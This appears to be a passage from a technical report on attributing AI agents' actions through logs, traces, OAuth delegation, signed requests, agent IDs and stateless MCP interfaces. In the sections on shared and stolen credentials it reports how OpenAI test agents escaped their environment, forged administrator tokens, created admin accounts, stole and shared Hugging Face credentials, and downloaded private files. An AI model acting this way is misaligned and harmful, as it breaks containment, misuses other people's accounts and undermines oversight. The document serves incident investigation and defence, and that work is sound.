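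These changes can make an investigator miss records. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* advises that monitoring tools built on version 1.36 or earlier should keep producing the old format by default and offer newer formats as an option. This stops an upgrade from breaking the operator's existing searches, but two agents at the same firm may then use different names for the same field. A search for `gen_ai.provider.name` would miss every span that still uses `gen_ai.system`, so the investigator needs to know which version each agent used at the time.

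The conventions also make recording content optional, so a span can show that an agent called a delete tool without showing which folder it asked to delete. The agent ID field identifies the software that ran but, as TinyFish points out, not who authorised it.

### Trace propagation in MCP

With MCP, the harness may send the delete call to an MCP server, which then sends a request to the storage company's API. A trace can connect the transcript to the deletion only if it continues through both steps.

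MCP puts trace information inside the message, in a field called `_meta`, so tracing also works when two programs on the same machine exchange messages without HTTP. The field can hold `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`, a third W3C format for extra details such as a customer ID. Some MCP software already did this before the protocol's documentation covered it. The proposal to document the practice argued that developers might otherwise choose different names for the same field, which would break traces. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists the resulting guidance among the minor changes in the version of 28 July 2026.

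The release notes from Model Context Protocol (2026) report that the project's four main software libraries, for TypeScript, Python, Go and C#, supported the new version on release day. An earlier announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) described the goal as a single trace from the user's application through the MCP client and server to whatever the server calls next.

That result depends on every program along the path, and the specification doesn't require clients to send trace information. Support varies between versions of the same library. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has to modify the internal code of version 1 of the Python library to continue traces on the server, while version 2 passes them on without this change. The Ruby library leaves the trace fields in incoming messages untouched, but the tool's developer may still have to attach them to the next request.

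Some gateways already continue traces. IBM documents one, ContextForge, that reads the incoming trace ID, creates its own span and passes a new `traceparent` to the MCP servers behind it. According to its documentation on pkg.go.dev, a Go package for Docker's agent software sends trace information through `_meta` and has fields for the MCP request ID and session ID. A proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, a standard that connects code editors to coding agents, reserves the same three field names, so a trace could start in the editor.

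If the storage company runs its own MCP server, the firm's trace ID may reach the company, which decides whether to keep it. If the firm or another supplier runs the server, the server's call to the storage API crosses a company boundary, and the trace may end there for the usual reasons. Saving the storage company's request ID in the server's span would link the trace to the storage company's record of the call.

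### Three ways to join records

The most reliable join uses a shared identifier. For the missing folder, the transcript contains the tool-call ID and the storage company's log contains the request ID. The harness's log contains both, so it connects the other two records. If the harness recorded the wrong request ID, the tool call would join to the wrong deletion, so it's worth checking that the operation and folder also agree.

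Without a shared identifier, an investigator can match records by their content. The transcript contains a request to delete a folder, and the storage log records a deletion at the same path. This match is good evidence if the log has only one deletion at that path. A match for the 14:00 call is much weaker evidence, because several agents may list the same folder every few minutes. Longer content is more distinctive, so the text of the 14:06 email could identify it among thousands of messages.

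Small differences can hide a true match. One system may write a path with a leading slash and another without it, or a mail service may add a legal notice to the bottom of every email. A person would see the match, but the hashes would differ. The usual remedy is to convert both versions to a standard form before comparing them, for example by removing the notice, and to keep the originals as evidence. Matching content also can't distinguish a request from its retry, since both have the same content.

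The last resort is to join records on time, by looking for an entry close to when the agent made its call. This method needs the least information, but it produces the most false matches on a busy system.

### Joining the missing folder by time

Suppose the storage company removes folder paths and request IDs from the log before giving the firm a copy. The transcript contains no times, but the harness's debugging log shows that the delete request left at 14:05:02. The investigator looks for deletions made with the shared credential around that time. The firm's other agents produce an average of two delete requests a minute with the same credential, at random and independently of one another.

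Under these assumptions, the number of unrelated deletes in a window follows a *Poisson distribution*, the standard model for counts of independent random events. If the window lasts $w$ minutes, the average number of unrelated deletes is $\mu = 2w$, and the probability of at least one is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - e^{-\mu}$$

A 10-second window, five seconds on each side, is one-sixth of a minute, so $\mu = 0.33$. A 120-second window has $\mu = 4$. If the window also contains the agent's own delete and the investigator picks an entry at random, the probability of picking the agent's delete is $(1 - e^{-\mu})/\mu$.

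| Window | Unrelated deletes, on average | Chance of at least one | Chance that a random pick is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.33 | 28% | 85% |
| 120 seconds | 4 | 98% | 25% |

The investigator would need a window of about 1.5 seconds to get the chance of including an unrelated delete below 5%. A window that short is possible only if the two companies' clocks agree very closely and the service handles the request quickly.

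Even if the window contains only one entry, it can be the wrong one. If the agent's request never reached the storage company, the log has no entry for it, but a 10-second window would still contain exactly one unrelated delete about 24% of the time. An investigator expecting one match could mistake that delete for the agent's. Agents also tend to work in bursts. An agent cleaning up old files might send fifty deletes in ten seconds and then none for an hour, so the average rate can badly understate the risk at a particular moment.

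A saved request ID removes this ambiguity. Suppose the harness kept the ID from the storage company's response, and the company supplies a log that still contains request IDs. The investigator can search the log for that ID and find the one matching entry, however many deletes the other agents sent that minute. The path in that entry shows whether the agent deleted the missing folder or a different one. If it was a different one, the investigator can rule out this call and look for another deletion.

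### Retries, batching and clock error

A single tool call can produce several log entries if the request is retried. For example, a model may request one copy operation, but if the first attempt times out, the harness or a gateway may send the request again without involving the model. The storage log then contains two entries with different request IDs, and an investigator could wrongly attribute the second to another agent. A similar problem occurs in MCP when a connection breaks before the response arrives. Under the July 2026 version, a client that repeats the request must give it a new ID.

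The remedy is to log every attempt separately and give all attempts at one action a common label. An idempotency key can serve as that label for services that accept one. In the example, if the copies at 14:02 and 14:03 have the same key, the second was a retry of the first. If the keys differ, the harness treated them as separate actions, although the model may have generated the second call because the first appeared to have failed. For requests without a key, such as many deletes, the harness can use its tool-call ID as the common label and record each attempt's request ID beside it. OpenTelemetry's HTTP conventions also include a field for how many times a program has resent a request.

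An agent can batch several actions into one request. If it sends one request to delete 40 files, the storage service might write 40 log entries. An investigator who expects one entry per call would match the first and wrongly attribute the other 39 to someone else. Conversely, Microsoft 365 can combine several email accesses into one record. An investigator can avoid these mismatches by matching on the request ID and object ID together, allowing one call to match many entries, and checking that the number of files in the request equals the number of results. Each file needs its own recorded outcome, because a service may delete 38 of them and refuse to delete the other two.

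Clock error, caused by drift, affects every match that depends on time. Two logs may also record different moments, such as when the harness sent a request and when the service finished it, which is the time CloudTrail records. A long copy could therefore produce times several minutes apart even with perfect clocks. Operators can reduce these mismatches by synchronising their clocks with a standard time source and recording when each request leaves and when its response arrives.

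An investigator can use one reliable match to correct the timestamps of other entries in the same log. Suppose the harness sent the second copy request at 14:03:10 and got the response at 14:03:12, and the storage log records the same request ID at 14:03:52. The service must have finished the request between the two harness times, so its clock was 40 to 42 seconds ahead of the harness's. The harness sent the delete request at 14:05:02 and got a response at 14:05:03. If the clock difference stayed the same, the storage log's entry for the delete should fall between 14:05:42 and 14:05:45. With an average of two unrelated deletes a minute, that three-second window would contain at least one of them about 10% of the time, compared with 98% for the two-minute window.

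The order of events can help when nobody knows the clock error. The agent sent the delete after its second copy and before the email, and the same office-software company logged all three actions. If the company's machines share a reliable clock, the delete entry must fall between the other two in its log, whatever the harness's clock showed. But the copy and email entries are about three minutes apart, and the other agents would send six unrelated deletes in that time on average, so the investigator would still need the path or the request ID to identify the right one.

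## Which agent acted: shared, delegated and stolen credentials

Suppose the investigator has used the request ID to find the storage company's entry for the 14:05 deletion, and its identity field contains `archive-service@firm.example`. The service filled in that field by looking up the account the credential belongs to, so either the firm's archiving agent or another holder of the same credential could have deleted the folder.

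Someone reading the entry could take it to identify any of five things.

| | In the example | Where the evidence usually is |
|---|---|---|
| Account | the storage account that owns the credential | the service's log |
| User | the employee who asked for the archive | the transcript |
| Operator | the firm | the service's customer records |
| Agent run | the run that began around 14:00 | the transcript, once joined to the log |
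| Model | the version that produced the delete call | the records of the harness or the model's supplier |

The entry directly shows only the account. To identify the run, the investigator needs another fact, such as that no other run used the credential that afternoon. These distinctions matter when the firm decides what to fix, because a fault in the model may also affect other firms' agents, whereas a badly worded request from the employee affects only this job.

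Agents running on two different models took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August 2026. Some of them posted a stolen Hugging Face credential on an improvised message board, and an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol later used a credential from that board to read ten protected rows of a dataset. Such a credential is tied to an account, so it would not have shown Hugging Face which model was making a request.

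### Many agents with one credential

The message board was on Artifactory, a program for storing software packages. OpenAI ran its own copy so that agents in tests could install packages without direct internet access, and it deliberately gave many of them the same credential. The agents used that credential to write their messages and at first did not need to exploit any vulnerability. A record of a message's author would therefore contain the same identity whichever agent had written it.

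The problem gets worse when agents create new accounts. According to OpenAI, on 26 June an agent used the shared credential to get a legitimate refresh token, which a program exchanges for a new access token. The agent submitted it with a forged administrator token. The forged token's signature was invalid, but a flaw in Artifactory caused the service to return a valid administrator token. Agents then created two users with administrator powers, one of them called `minizfe78`. An investigator who finds a later action by `minizfe78` can look for the entry recording the account's creation, and then for the token used to create it. That trail leads back to the shared credential, so only other records, such as transcripts, can identify the agent.

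OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research jobs on 5 and 6 July, but on 9 July agents obtained anonymous access tokens, valid for a year, from Artifactory. Removing a shared credential doesn't improve attribution if the service also accepts anonymous callers.

Firms also share credentials among agents for administrative reasons. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) describes platforms on which customers create an agent for each chat channel, code repository or automated process. The employee who creates an agent usually lacks the authority to issue credentials for the services it will use, so in practice all the agents share one credential and the service cannot tell them apart.

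Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, advise against fixed API keys for agents because such keys contain no identity, are usually long-lived and work for anyone who copies them. They recommend giving each agent one stable identifier and short-lived credentials that it can prove are its own. If the firm in the example had done this, the storage log could have identified the archiving agent, but it might not have identified the run, because several runs of the same agent could use the same identifier.

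### An agent that uses a person's login

Coding agents often work on a programmer's own computer and use whatever logins are already there. Elastic, a software company, gave such agents to hundreds of its developers and describes the result in *13 million tool calls*. The agents ran commands under the developers' accounts, inside programs the developers had started, so the company's security software could not distinguish an agent's command from a person's.

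The same thing happens in online services. Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation* gives the example of an agent that uses a person's stored permission to fetch sales data from Salesforce. In the log, this can look like the person's normal use of Salesforce. An employee who deleted a folder by hand could also blame the agent, and a log entry with only the employee's name could not show which of them did it.

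Elastic solved part of the problem by recording more on its own side. Cursor, the coding tool its developers used, can run another program at set points, such as before a command or after a file edit. Elastic used this to run a script of about 280 lines that records the user, computer, agent, model, session ID and command or file path. In roughly two months, the script collected over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines. If a service's log shows that a developer deleted a file at 14:05, a matching event in these records is good evidence that the developer's agent did it.

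A missing event doesn't prove that the developer performed the action personally. Cursor reads its settings for these scripts only at startup, so Elastic's deployment at first appeared successful on machines that were recording nothing. A developer with administrator rights can also remove the script. Elastic points out that a machine which stays active but stops sending events is a warning sign.

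Auth0, which sells login software, recommends recording the user's approval of sensitive actions, such as exporting a customer list. The agent's software asks for permission, the user gets a prompt on their phone, and the agent receives a credential only if the user agrees. The log shows whether the user approved the request, refused it or let it expire. A recorded approval is better evidence that the user authorized the action than the agent's possession of the user's login, provided that the operator gives the approval and the later action the same label.

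### An agent that uses a stolen credential

On 10 July, one of OpenAI's test agents found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. It confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform and posted the credentials on the message board for other agents. If an agent made a request with one of these credentials, Hugging Face's log entry would show the credential owner's account, even though the owner had nothing to do with the request.

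The network address in a log may not help identify the agent that sent a request. OpenAI found that agents had broken into an application that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud computing company, and had used exposed credentials to send requests from it to other services. A log of such a request could contain the name of the credentials' owner and the network address of the Modal customer's application.

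An investigator can look for signs of theft by comparing the request with the owner's usual addresses, programs and working hours, and by searching public code and datasets for the credential. If it turns up there, the owner can plausibly say that someone else used it, but the possible culprits then include everyone who could have read it.

An agent can sometimes get into an account without stealing the owner's credential. On 12 July, an agent used Hugging Face's own signing material to forge a token, then used the token to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account. The group behind the 2023 Exchange Online intrusion forged its tokens in much the same way. The agent that uses a signing key may also not be the one that stole it. On 19 July, agents running on another OpenAI model found a signing key and forging code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to make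 a new administrator token.

A stolen credential can still help link one company's records to another's. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to an intrusion into its own systems, which suggested that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also seen the outside account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server, which made the evidence for a connection much stronger.

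### Impersonation and delegation in OAuth

When a person willingly lets an agent act for them, the credential can identify both the person and the agent. Many online services use *OAuth*, a set of standards that let a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. An *authorization server* checks the permission and issues an *access token*, which the program sends with each request. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a program can exchange one token for another and distinguishes two ways of acting for someone else.

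With *impersonation*, the program gets a token that identifies only the person, so the receiving service cannot distinguish the two, although the authorization server may be able to. With *delegation*, the program keeps its own identity, and the token shows that the program is acting for the person.

Suppose the employee's request went to a planning agent, which handed the folder work to an archiving agent. The planning agent passes on a token that already identifies the employee and itself. The archiving agent sends this to the firm's authorization server as the *subject token*, along with a token of its own as the *actor token*. If the server supports delegation, it can return a new token for the storage service. Decoded, and without its expiry time, the token might contain:

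```
{
  "iss": "https://login.firm.example",
  "aud": "https://storage.example",
  "sub": "employee@firm.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://agents.firm.example/archiver",
    "act": {
      "sub": "https://agents.firm.example/planner"
    }
  }
}
```

Each named field is a *claim*. `iss` identifies the server that issued the token, and `aud` identifies the service the token is for. The outer `sub`, short for subject, identifies the employee. The outer `act` claim identifies the current actor, the archiving agent, and the `act` claim nested inside it identifies the planning agent that acted earlier. A longer chain would have more nested `act` claims, with the earliest actor in the innermost one. If the archiving agent had sent no actor token, the standard would have allowed only impersonation.

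A storage service can process this token correctly and still leave part of the chain out of its log. Jones and colleagues describe earlier actors as "informational only" and tell services to ignore them when deciding whether to allow a request. A service that logs only the identities it used for that decision would record the employee and the archiving agent. If the planning agent had misread the employee's instructions, the log would not show that it was involved.

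To preserve the delegation chain, the service has to log the issuer, the subject and the whole `act` claim with each request. It should also log the token's unique ID, if there is one, with its own request ID. The authorization server needs to record both the token it received and the token it issued at every exchange, because the standard creates no lasting link between them. Carleton recommends keeping the issuer and the agent's identifier together in audit records, since two issuers could use the same identifier for different agents.

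The accuracy of even a complete chain depends on the authorization server. The server's signature shows that it issued the token, but the planning agent has signed nothing. If the server made an error or someone took control of it, the chain could include an agent that was never involved. The chain also doesn't identify the model, and it identifies the run only if the firm gives each run its own identifier.

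### IETF drafts on agent identity

RFC 8693 is a published standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops most of the internet's technical standards. The newer work on agents consists of *Internet-Drafts*, which anyone can submit and which expire after six months unless updated. A draft gains some standing when an IETF working group adopts it, but it can still change or be abandoned.

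The draft by Kasselman and colleagues is the furthest along of those specifically about agents. It treats an agent as a *workload*, a running program that needs its own identity, and explains how to combine existing standards to provide one. In IDPro's *Assembly Required*, one of the draft's authors argues that the industry has the necessary standards and lacks only agreement on how to combine them.

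In the draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) points out that there are no consistent rules for using the `act` claim across different kinds of token. The draft separates three identities that someone reading a log could easily confuse: the registered program, the person or organisation that gave permission, and the actor using that permission. In another draft, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) add rules for preserving and checking a chain of actors over several token exchanges. They define six versions, which differ in how much of the chain each recipient can see and in whether the chain is only declared or can also be verified.

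Other proposals address related problems. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines evidence of the user's consent with delegation through several agents. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026) proposes hiding the underlying OAuth tokens from agents and keeping tamper-evident records of delegation. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026) discusses how agents could use the standards of WIMSE, the IETF working group on workload identity. Carleton's draft would let the company that hosts a customer's agents vouch for each one, so a service could accept a new agent without registering it first.

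| Draft | Latest revision and date | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kasselman and colleagues | 03, 6 July 2026 | adopted by the WIMSE working group and replaced by `draft-ietf-wimse-aims` |
| Carleton | 00, August 2026 | individual draft, expires 4 February 2027 |
| McGuinness | 00, April 2026 | individual draft, expires 1 November 2026 |
| Prasad and colleagues | 01, 15 June 2026 | individual draft, expires 17 December 2026 |
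| Liu and colleagues | 00, 6 July 2026 | individual draft, expires 7 January 2027 |
| Sweeney | 00, July 2026 | individual draft, expires 29 January 2027 |
| Ni and Liu | 02, 28 February 2026 | individual draft, expired 1 September 2026 |

The OAuth working group was already working on related drafts in 2025. One defines *transaction tokens*, which carry the details of a single job between services inside a company, and had reached revision 11 by August 2026. Another covers passing a person's identity from a company's login system to an outside application, and had reached revision 04. For an investigator in 2026, all this work is mostly a guide to what future logs might contain. Carleton works for Anthropic, but he states in his draft that it describes no shipped product, and its section on attribution is still a short list of intentions.

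### Signed requests

Most access tokens are *bearer tokens*, which work for whoever holds them. A signed request is harder to misuse because the sender proves that it has a secret key without sending the key. In February 2024 the IETF published HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), a standard way to sign HTTP requests.

The sender first chooses which parts of the request to sign. It puts them into a text with a fixed format, signs the text with its private key, and sends the signature in one header and the list of signed parts in another. For the delete request, the list might read:

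`Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path");created=1791209102;keyid="archiver-7"`

The sender signs a text that lists the operation, the service's hostname and the folder's path, along with the time of signing and a label for the key. The storage service rebuilds this text from the request it received and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if someone changed the path on the way. If the signed text had left out the path, the signature would still be valid after the change, so an investigator has to look at which parts of the request the sender signed.

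Kasselman and colleagues recommend signatures of this kind for requests that pass through gateways, because the signature can remain intact when a gateway ends one secure connection and opens another. They warn that someone could copy a signed request and send it again. Services can reduce this risk by accepting signatures only for a short time and rejecting any request whose unique ID they have already received.

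*Web Bot Auth* applies the same method to bots that visit websites. The company that runs a bot publishes its public keys at a standard address on its own domain, and the bot's requests include a header with the keys' location. The IETF formed a working group on the subject in 2025, and the ChatGPT agent launched that year signed its web requests this way. A valid signature is good evidence that the request came from the company's system. But if the company signs all users' requests with one key, the signature identifies the company but not the user or the run.

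Signatures are most useful to an investigator if the service stores them with the signed parts of the request and the public key, because the investigator can then repeat the check months later. If the log contains only a note that the signature was valid, the investigator has to trust that the service checked it correctly. In either case, the signature is evidence only of which key signed the request, so it can't rule out an attacker who stole the key or made the harness sign the request.

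### Identifiers for agents

Alan Chan, who co-wrote *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, and other researchers have proposed going further and giving agents identifiers that outsiders can look up. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) discusses identifiers that would show whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and which one. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) suggests attaching an ID to each *instance* of a system, such as a single chat session. People dealing with that instance could use the ID to find information such as its safety certifications or whom to contact if it malfunctions.

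Agent IDs could help make agents accountable. A company harmed by an agent could report the agent's ID, and an investigator could use it to find the operator. Combining reports about the same agent from different companies might reveal a pattern that no single company could see. Operators who expected this would have a reason to supervise their agents more carefully. This works only if the ID leads to a person or organisation that can be held responsible, so somebody has to verify who that is. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes ways to link agents and their actions to legal identities.

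One objection is that services may not bother to check the IDs. Checking costs money, and a storage company already paid by the account holder may see little benefit in knowing which of the customer's agents sent a request. Supporters can reply that services with much to lose, such as banks, could refuse high-risk requests from unidentified agents or set lower limits for them. Carleton's draft tries to reduce the cost by requiring changes mainly at the authorization server. A service can also log a signed ID now and check it only if there is a dispute, whereas an unsigned ID that nobody checks is little better as evidence than a client name.

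A more serious objection is that a misbehaving or attacker-controlled agent may leave out its ID. The usual reply is to have the harness or a gateway attach the ID where the model can't change it. Kasselman and colleagues similarly say that the model must not have access to the agent's credentials. Attaching the ID outside the model should work for an ordinary agent that misunderstands a request and deletes the wrong folder. It would have been much less reliable in the July intrusion, when agents gained full control of the machine around their test environment, found their own routes to the internet, and used people's valid credentials. A service that accepts requests from people can't reject every request without an agent ID, so an agent with a stolen login can pass as a person.

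IDs could therefore help most with agents whose operators already cooperate. This is still useful, because mistakes by those agents also need investigating, and identifying the agents leaves fewer unexplained requests to examine. But it only weakly supports the claim that IDs would make the most dangerous agents accountable.

Permanent IDs also create a privacy problem. If an employee's agent used the same ID for office storage, a medical booking and a job application, the companies involved could compare records and learn things about the employee that none of them knew alone. One answer is to give the agent a different ID at each service and let only the issuer connect them. OpenID Connect, a common login standard built on OAuth, already allows this for people. The issuer could then reveal the connection when a court or an agreed procedure required it. Prasad and colleagues similarly let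 some recipients see only part of a delegation chain.

These measures slow investigations, because two companies holding different IDs for the same agent can't match their records without the issuer. They also make the issuer's records a valuable target for attackers. The delay seems worth accepting for routine requests, since most will never need investigation. The case for an ID is stronger when actions are hard to undo, and *IDs for AI Systems* suggests concentrating on uses with large effects, such as making payments or contacting people. In the missing-folder case, a separate ID for each service would have been enough, because the office-software company recorded all the disputed actions and the firm, as issuer, could have connected the ID to the run.

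## Stateless interfaces: what each request shows and what it hides

The storage company's entry for 14:05 contains the folder's full path, so an investigator can tell which folder the request was for without reading any other entry. On some other interfaces, a program first opens a folder and then sends a command to delete "the current folder", so an investigator needs the earlier request to know which folder that was. An interface is *stateless* if each request contains all the context the server needs to process it. Many web APIs are stateless, and MCP became stateless in July 2026.

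### Fielding's definition

Roy Fielding, one of the designers of HTTP, described stateless interfaces in *Representational State Transfer (REST)*, a chapter of his doctoral dissertation (2000). Each request must contain all the information needed to understand it and can't rely on context stored on the server. The client keeps the *session state*, meaning whatever must be remembered about the exchange so far.

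Fielding claimed three benefits of stateless interfaces. The server can free its resources quickly after each request, and the system is easier to observe and recovers more easily from partial failures. He called the ease of observation *visibility*, and explained that a monitoring system "does not have to look beyond a single request datum" to determine the full nature of a request. Someone reading a log is in much the same position. He also listed two drawbacks. Clients repeatedly send the same data, and the server has less control over how the application behaves, because that depends on the client's software.

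A service with a stateless interface can still store data. The storage company may hold the firm's folders for years, and one stateless delete request can remove a folder permanently. The result of a request also depends on the stored data, so repeating the same delete request produces a "not found" error.

Even the target of a request can depend on what the service has stored. Fielding gives the example of a source code file that people can identify as the "latest revision" or as "revision number 1.2.7". "Latest revision" refers to a different version after each change. A request to delete the latest revision is complete in his sense, because the server can act on it, but someone reading it three months later has to find out which revision was the latest at the time.

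### The argument that the log is enough

Supporters of stateless interfaces say that they make problems easier to investigate. Kurtis Van Gent, who helps maintain MCP and works at Google Cloud, makes this point in Agentic AI Foundation's *Stateless*, an account of a conference talk. If a request is self-contained, a programmer can inspect it directly and doesn't have to reconstruct what led up to it. Applied to an agent's actions, the argument runs as follows:

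1. Each request contains its full context.
2. The service logs the whole request.
3. The context in the request is true.
4. Therefore, the service's log is enough to reconstruct what the agent did.

"Full context" here can only mean the context the server needs, which normally leaves out the reason for the action. Even if the question is only what the agent did, the argument assumes complete logging, honest callers, and a way to tell the agent's requests from everyone else's.

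### Logs that omit the body

Gateways often log a request's headers but not its body, the main content, which can be long and may be confidential. Under the July 2026 version of MCP, the agent's call to a tool that deletes folders might look like this:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Name: delete_folder
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 4, "method": "tools/call",
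 "params": {
   "name": "delete_folder",
   "arguments": {"path": "/reports/2019"},
   "_meta": {
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
       {"name": "archiver", "version": "1.0"},
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}}}}
```

Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers so that gateways can direct and inspect requests without reading the body. A gateway that logs only headers would record a call to `delete_folder` but not the folder's path. When a client reads a resource, such as a file, `Mcp-Name` contains the resource's address, so the same log could identify the file.

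A tool's developer can close this gap by marking a parameter, which makes clients copy its value into a header. In the documentation's example, a tool runs SQL on a Google database, and its developer has marked the region but not the query. The headers therefore show a call to `execute_sql` in `us-west1`, while the query `SELECT * FROM users` appears only in the body. Developers can mark only text, whole numbers and true-or-false values, so they couldn't mark a list of 40 files to delete. Clients must also encode values that a header can't safely hold as plain text, such as a folder name in Chinese. A search for that name would miss these entries unless the investigator decoded them first.

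A server that reads the body must reject a request whose headers and body disagree. If the server follows this rule, the headers of an accepted request reliably show what is in the parts of the body they repeat. *Governance as Infrastructure* (Nwodo and Garg, 2026) recommends treating a mismatch as a security event, since a caller could use it to get a forbidden operation past a gateway that checks only headers.

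### Context that the caller supplies

Because the session state stays with the client, the server often has to rely on the client's report of what happened earlier. For example, when an MCP server needs a user to confirm an action, it answers the first call with a question and a result type of `input_required`. The client then sends the call again with the user's answer. The server can also attach text called `requestState`, which the client sends back, so that any of the service's machines can finish the job without having seen the first call.

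In an example from Model Context Protocol, the question "Delete 3 files?" comes with a `requestState` in Base64, a common text encoding that anyone can reverse. It decodes to a step number and a list of three files called a, b and c. If a server used such a list without checking it, a client could get approval to delete these files and then send back a list of different ones. The server can prevent this by signing the `requestState`. An investigator who relies on the list needs to know whether the server signed it.

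The approval also comes from the client. If the harness sends "yes" without asking anyone, the server's log will look the same as if the employee had agreed. To find out whether a person approved the deletion, the investigator needs the operator's records.

A harness can shorten or alter earlier messages, including the model's own responses, before sending them to the model. A model API with no record of the earlier calls can't detect these changes.

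### Finding the requests of one run

Even complete and accurate requests can be hard to group. If the storage company's log contains 300 delete requests made with the firm's shared credential that afternoon, an investigator can understand each one separately, but nothing in them shows which came from the archiving agent's run.

Shaun Smith, who maintains MCP at Hugging Face, says the company first ran its MCP service without sessions. This worked well, but his team could not track which clients were making which calls, so it began using session IDs for its usage statistics. Nwodo and Garg write that without a session, operators have to build a way to connect related requests. A trace ID can do this if every program passes it on and the service records it in its log.

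### When a model API receives the whole conversation

Many APIs for AI models are stateless, so the harness sends the whole conversation with every call. This can be very useful to an investigator, because one late request may contain the whole run up to that point. Some suppliers also offer interfaces that store the conversation on their servers.

In the missing-folder example, the first request to the model contains the employee's instruction. The model responds with a call to list the folder, and the harness's second request contains the instruction, that call and its result. If the model makes one tool call at a time, the sixth request contains all five calls and their results. An investigator could learn from this request alone which folder the agent asked to delete and what result the harness returned. The request doesn't contain the model's final message, which comes in the response,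 so the operator should log responses too. It also doesn't contain times or the storage company's request IDs unless the harness added them to the text.

The drawback is volume. Let a *turn* be everything that the conversation gains between one request and the next, and suppose that each turn contains $k$ tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. The first request contains $k$ tokens, the second contains $2k$, and the last of $n$ requests contains $nk$. If the operator logs every request in full, the total is

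$$k + 2k + \dots + nk = k(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = k \cdot \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

The last step follows from writing the sum $1 + 2 + \dots + n$ twice, once forwards and once backwards. Each number and the one below it add up to $n+1$, and there are $n$ such pairs, so two copies of the sum equal $n(n+1)$.

For a run of 50 turns of 2,000 tokens each, logging every request in full stores 2,000 × 1,275, or 2.55 million tokens. Storing each turn once would take 100,000 tokens, so full logging stores 25.5 times as much. This ratio grows with the number of turns. With 100 turns, full logging stores 10.1 million tokens, about four times as much as with 50.

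At roughly four bytes per token, a 50-turn run takes up about 10 MB with full logging and 0.4 MB without the repetition. Either is small for one run, but 10,000 runs a day would take up about 100 GB or 4 GB, respectively. Requests also repeat the operator's standing instructions and the tool descriptions. If these come to 10,000 tokens, they add another 500,000 tokens over 50 calls.

The simplest way to save space is to keep only the last request and its response. This works if the harness never changes the history. But if the harness condensed the conversation after turn 30, the last request contains a summary in place of the first 30 turns, and the summary may omit the employee's instruction to keep the originals.

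A better method is to store each turn once under its content hash:

1. Split each request into turns and calculate a hash for each one.
2. If a hash is new, save the turn's text under it. If the store already contains that hash, save no new text.
3. Save a short record of the request with its time, its request ID and its hashes in order.

To rebuild request 37, the investigator looks up its 37 hashes and puts the texts back in order. The records of a 50-turn run contain 1,275 hashes. At 32 bytes per SHA-256 hash, they take up about 41 KB, a tenth of the space for the text. The operator can also hash the standing instructions and tool descriptions, and then store them again only when they change.

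The hashes also help detect changes to the history. Suppose requests 36 and 37 have the same first 11 hashes but different twelfth hashes. The harness must have changed turn 12 between the two calls, and the store contains both versions. The change may be harmless, such as shortening a long tool result. Formatting differences can also change a hash, so the software should convert turns to a standard form before hashing them.

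If the model's supplier logs the model's responses, the supplier can also compare them with the copies included in later requests. A mismatch would show that the harness altered the model's words. The operator's log alone couldn't show this if the harness had altered the response in both the log and the later request.

Some research software already records each request in full. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) describes TRACE, a program for experiments on AI agents. Before each model call, TRACE logs the full context and the exact request the harness sends to the provider. It also logs how the harness selects and inserts stored memories about the user. Researchers can therefore check what the model received instead of inferring it from the final output. Hagar used TRACE to run 3,000 trials testing how these memories affect which sources models cite.

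### MCP sessions in 2025

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) was stateful when connections between clients and tool servers used sessions. MCP's *Transports* (2025) gives the rules for the November 2025 version. An HTTP connection began with a handshake in which the client sent its name, protocol version and supported features. The server could respond with a session ID, which the client then had to include in every later request. The server could end the session at any time, and the client would then have to start a new one. According to Zuplo's *Transport and headers*, the session ID header was part of the protocol from the March 2025 version through the November 2025 version.

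Under these rules, the standard place for the client's name was the handshake, so a later tool call in an older log might contain only the session ID. To identify the client program, an investigator has to find the handshake with the same session ID. If the log no longer contains that handshake, or the server never issued a session ID, the name may be impossible to recover.

Previously, a client couldn't use the same request ID twice within a session, so the session ID and request ID together identified a single request. The July 2026 version has no session IDs and lets clients reuse request IDs, so requests no longer have this unique identifier.

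A session often did not correspond to one agent run. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions, reports that ChatGPT created a new session for every tool call and that Claude.ai did the same until recently. Most desktop programs created one session at launch and kept it until they closed. The missing-folder run could therefore appear as five sessions, or as a small part of a session that covered everything the employee did that day.

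Client programs didn't always follow the rules either. In the forum post *ChatGPT does NOT echo back mcp-session-id anymore*, a developer reports that ChatGPT stopped returning the session ID that servers gave it. This is one user's account, but if it's right, servers that relied on the ID would no longer have been able to group ChatGPT's calls.

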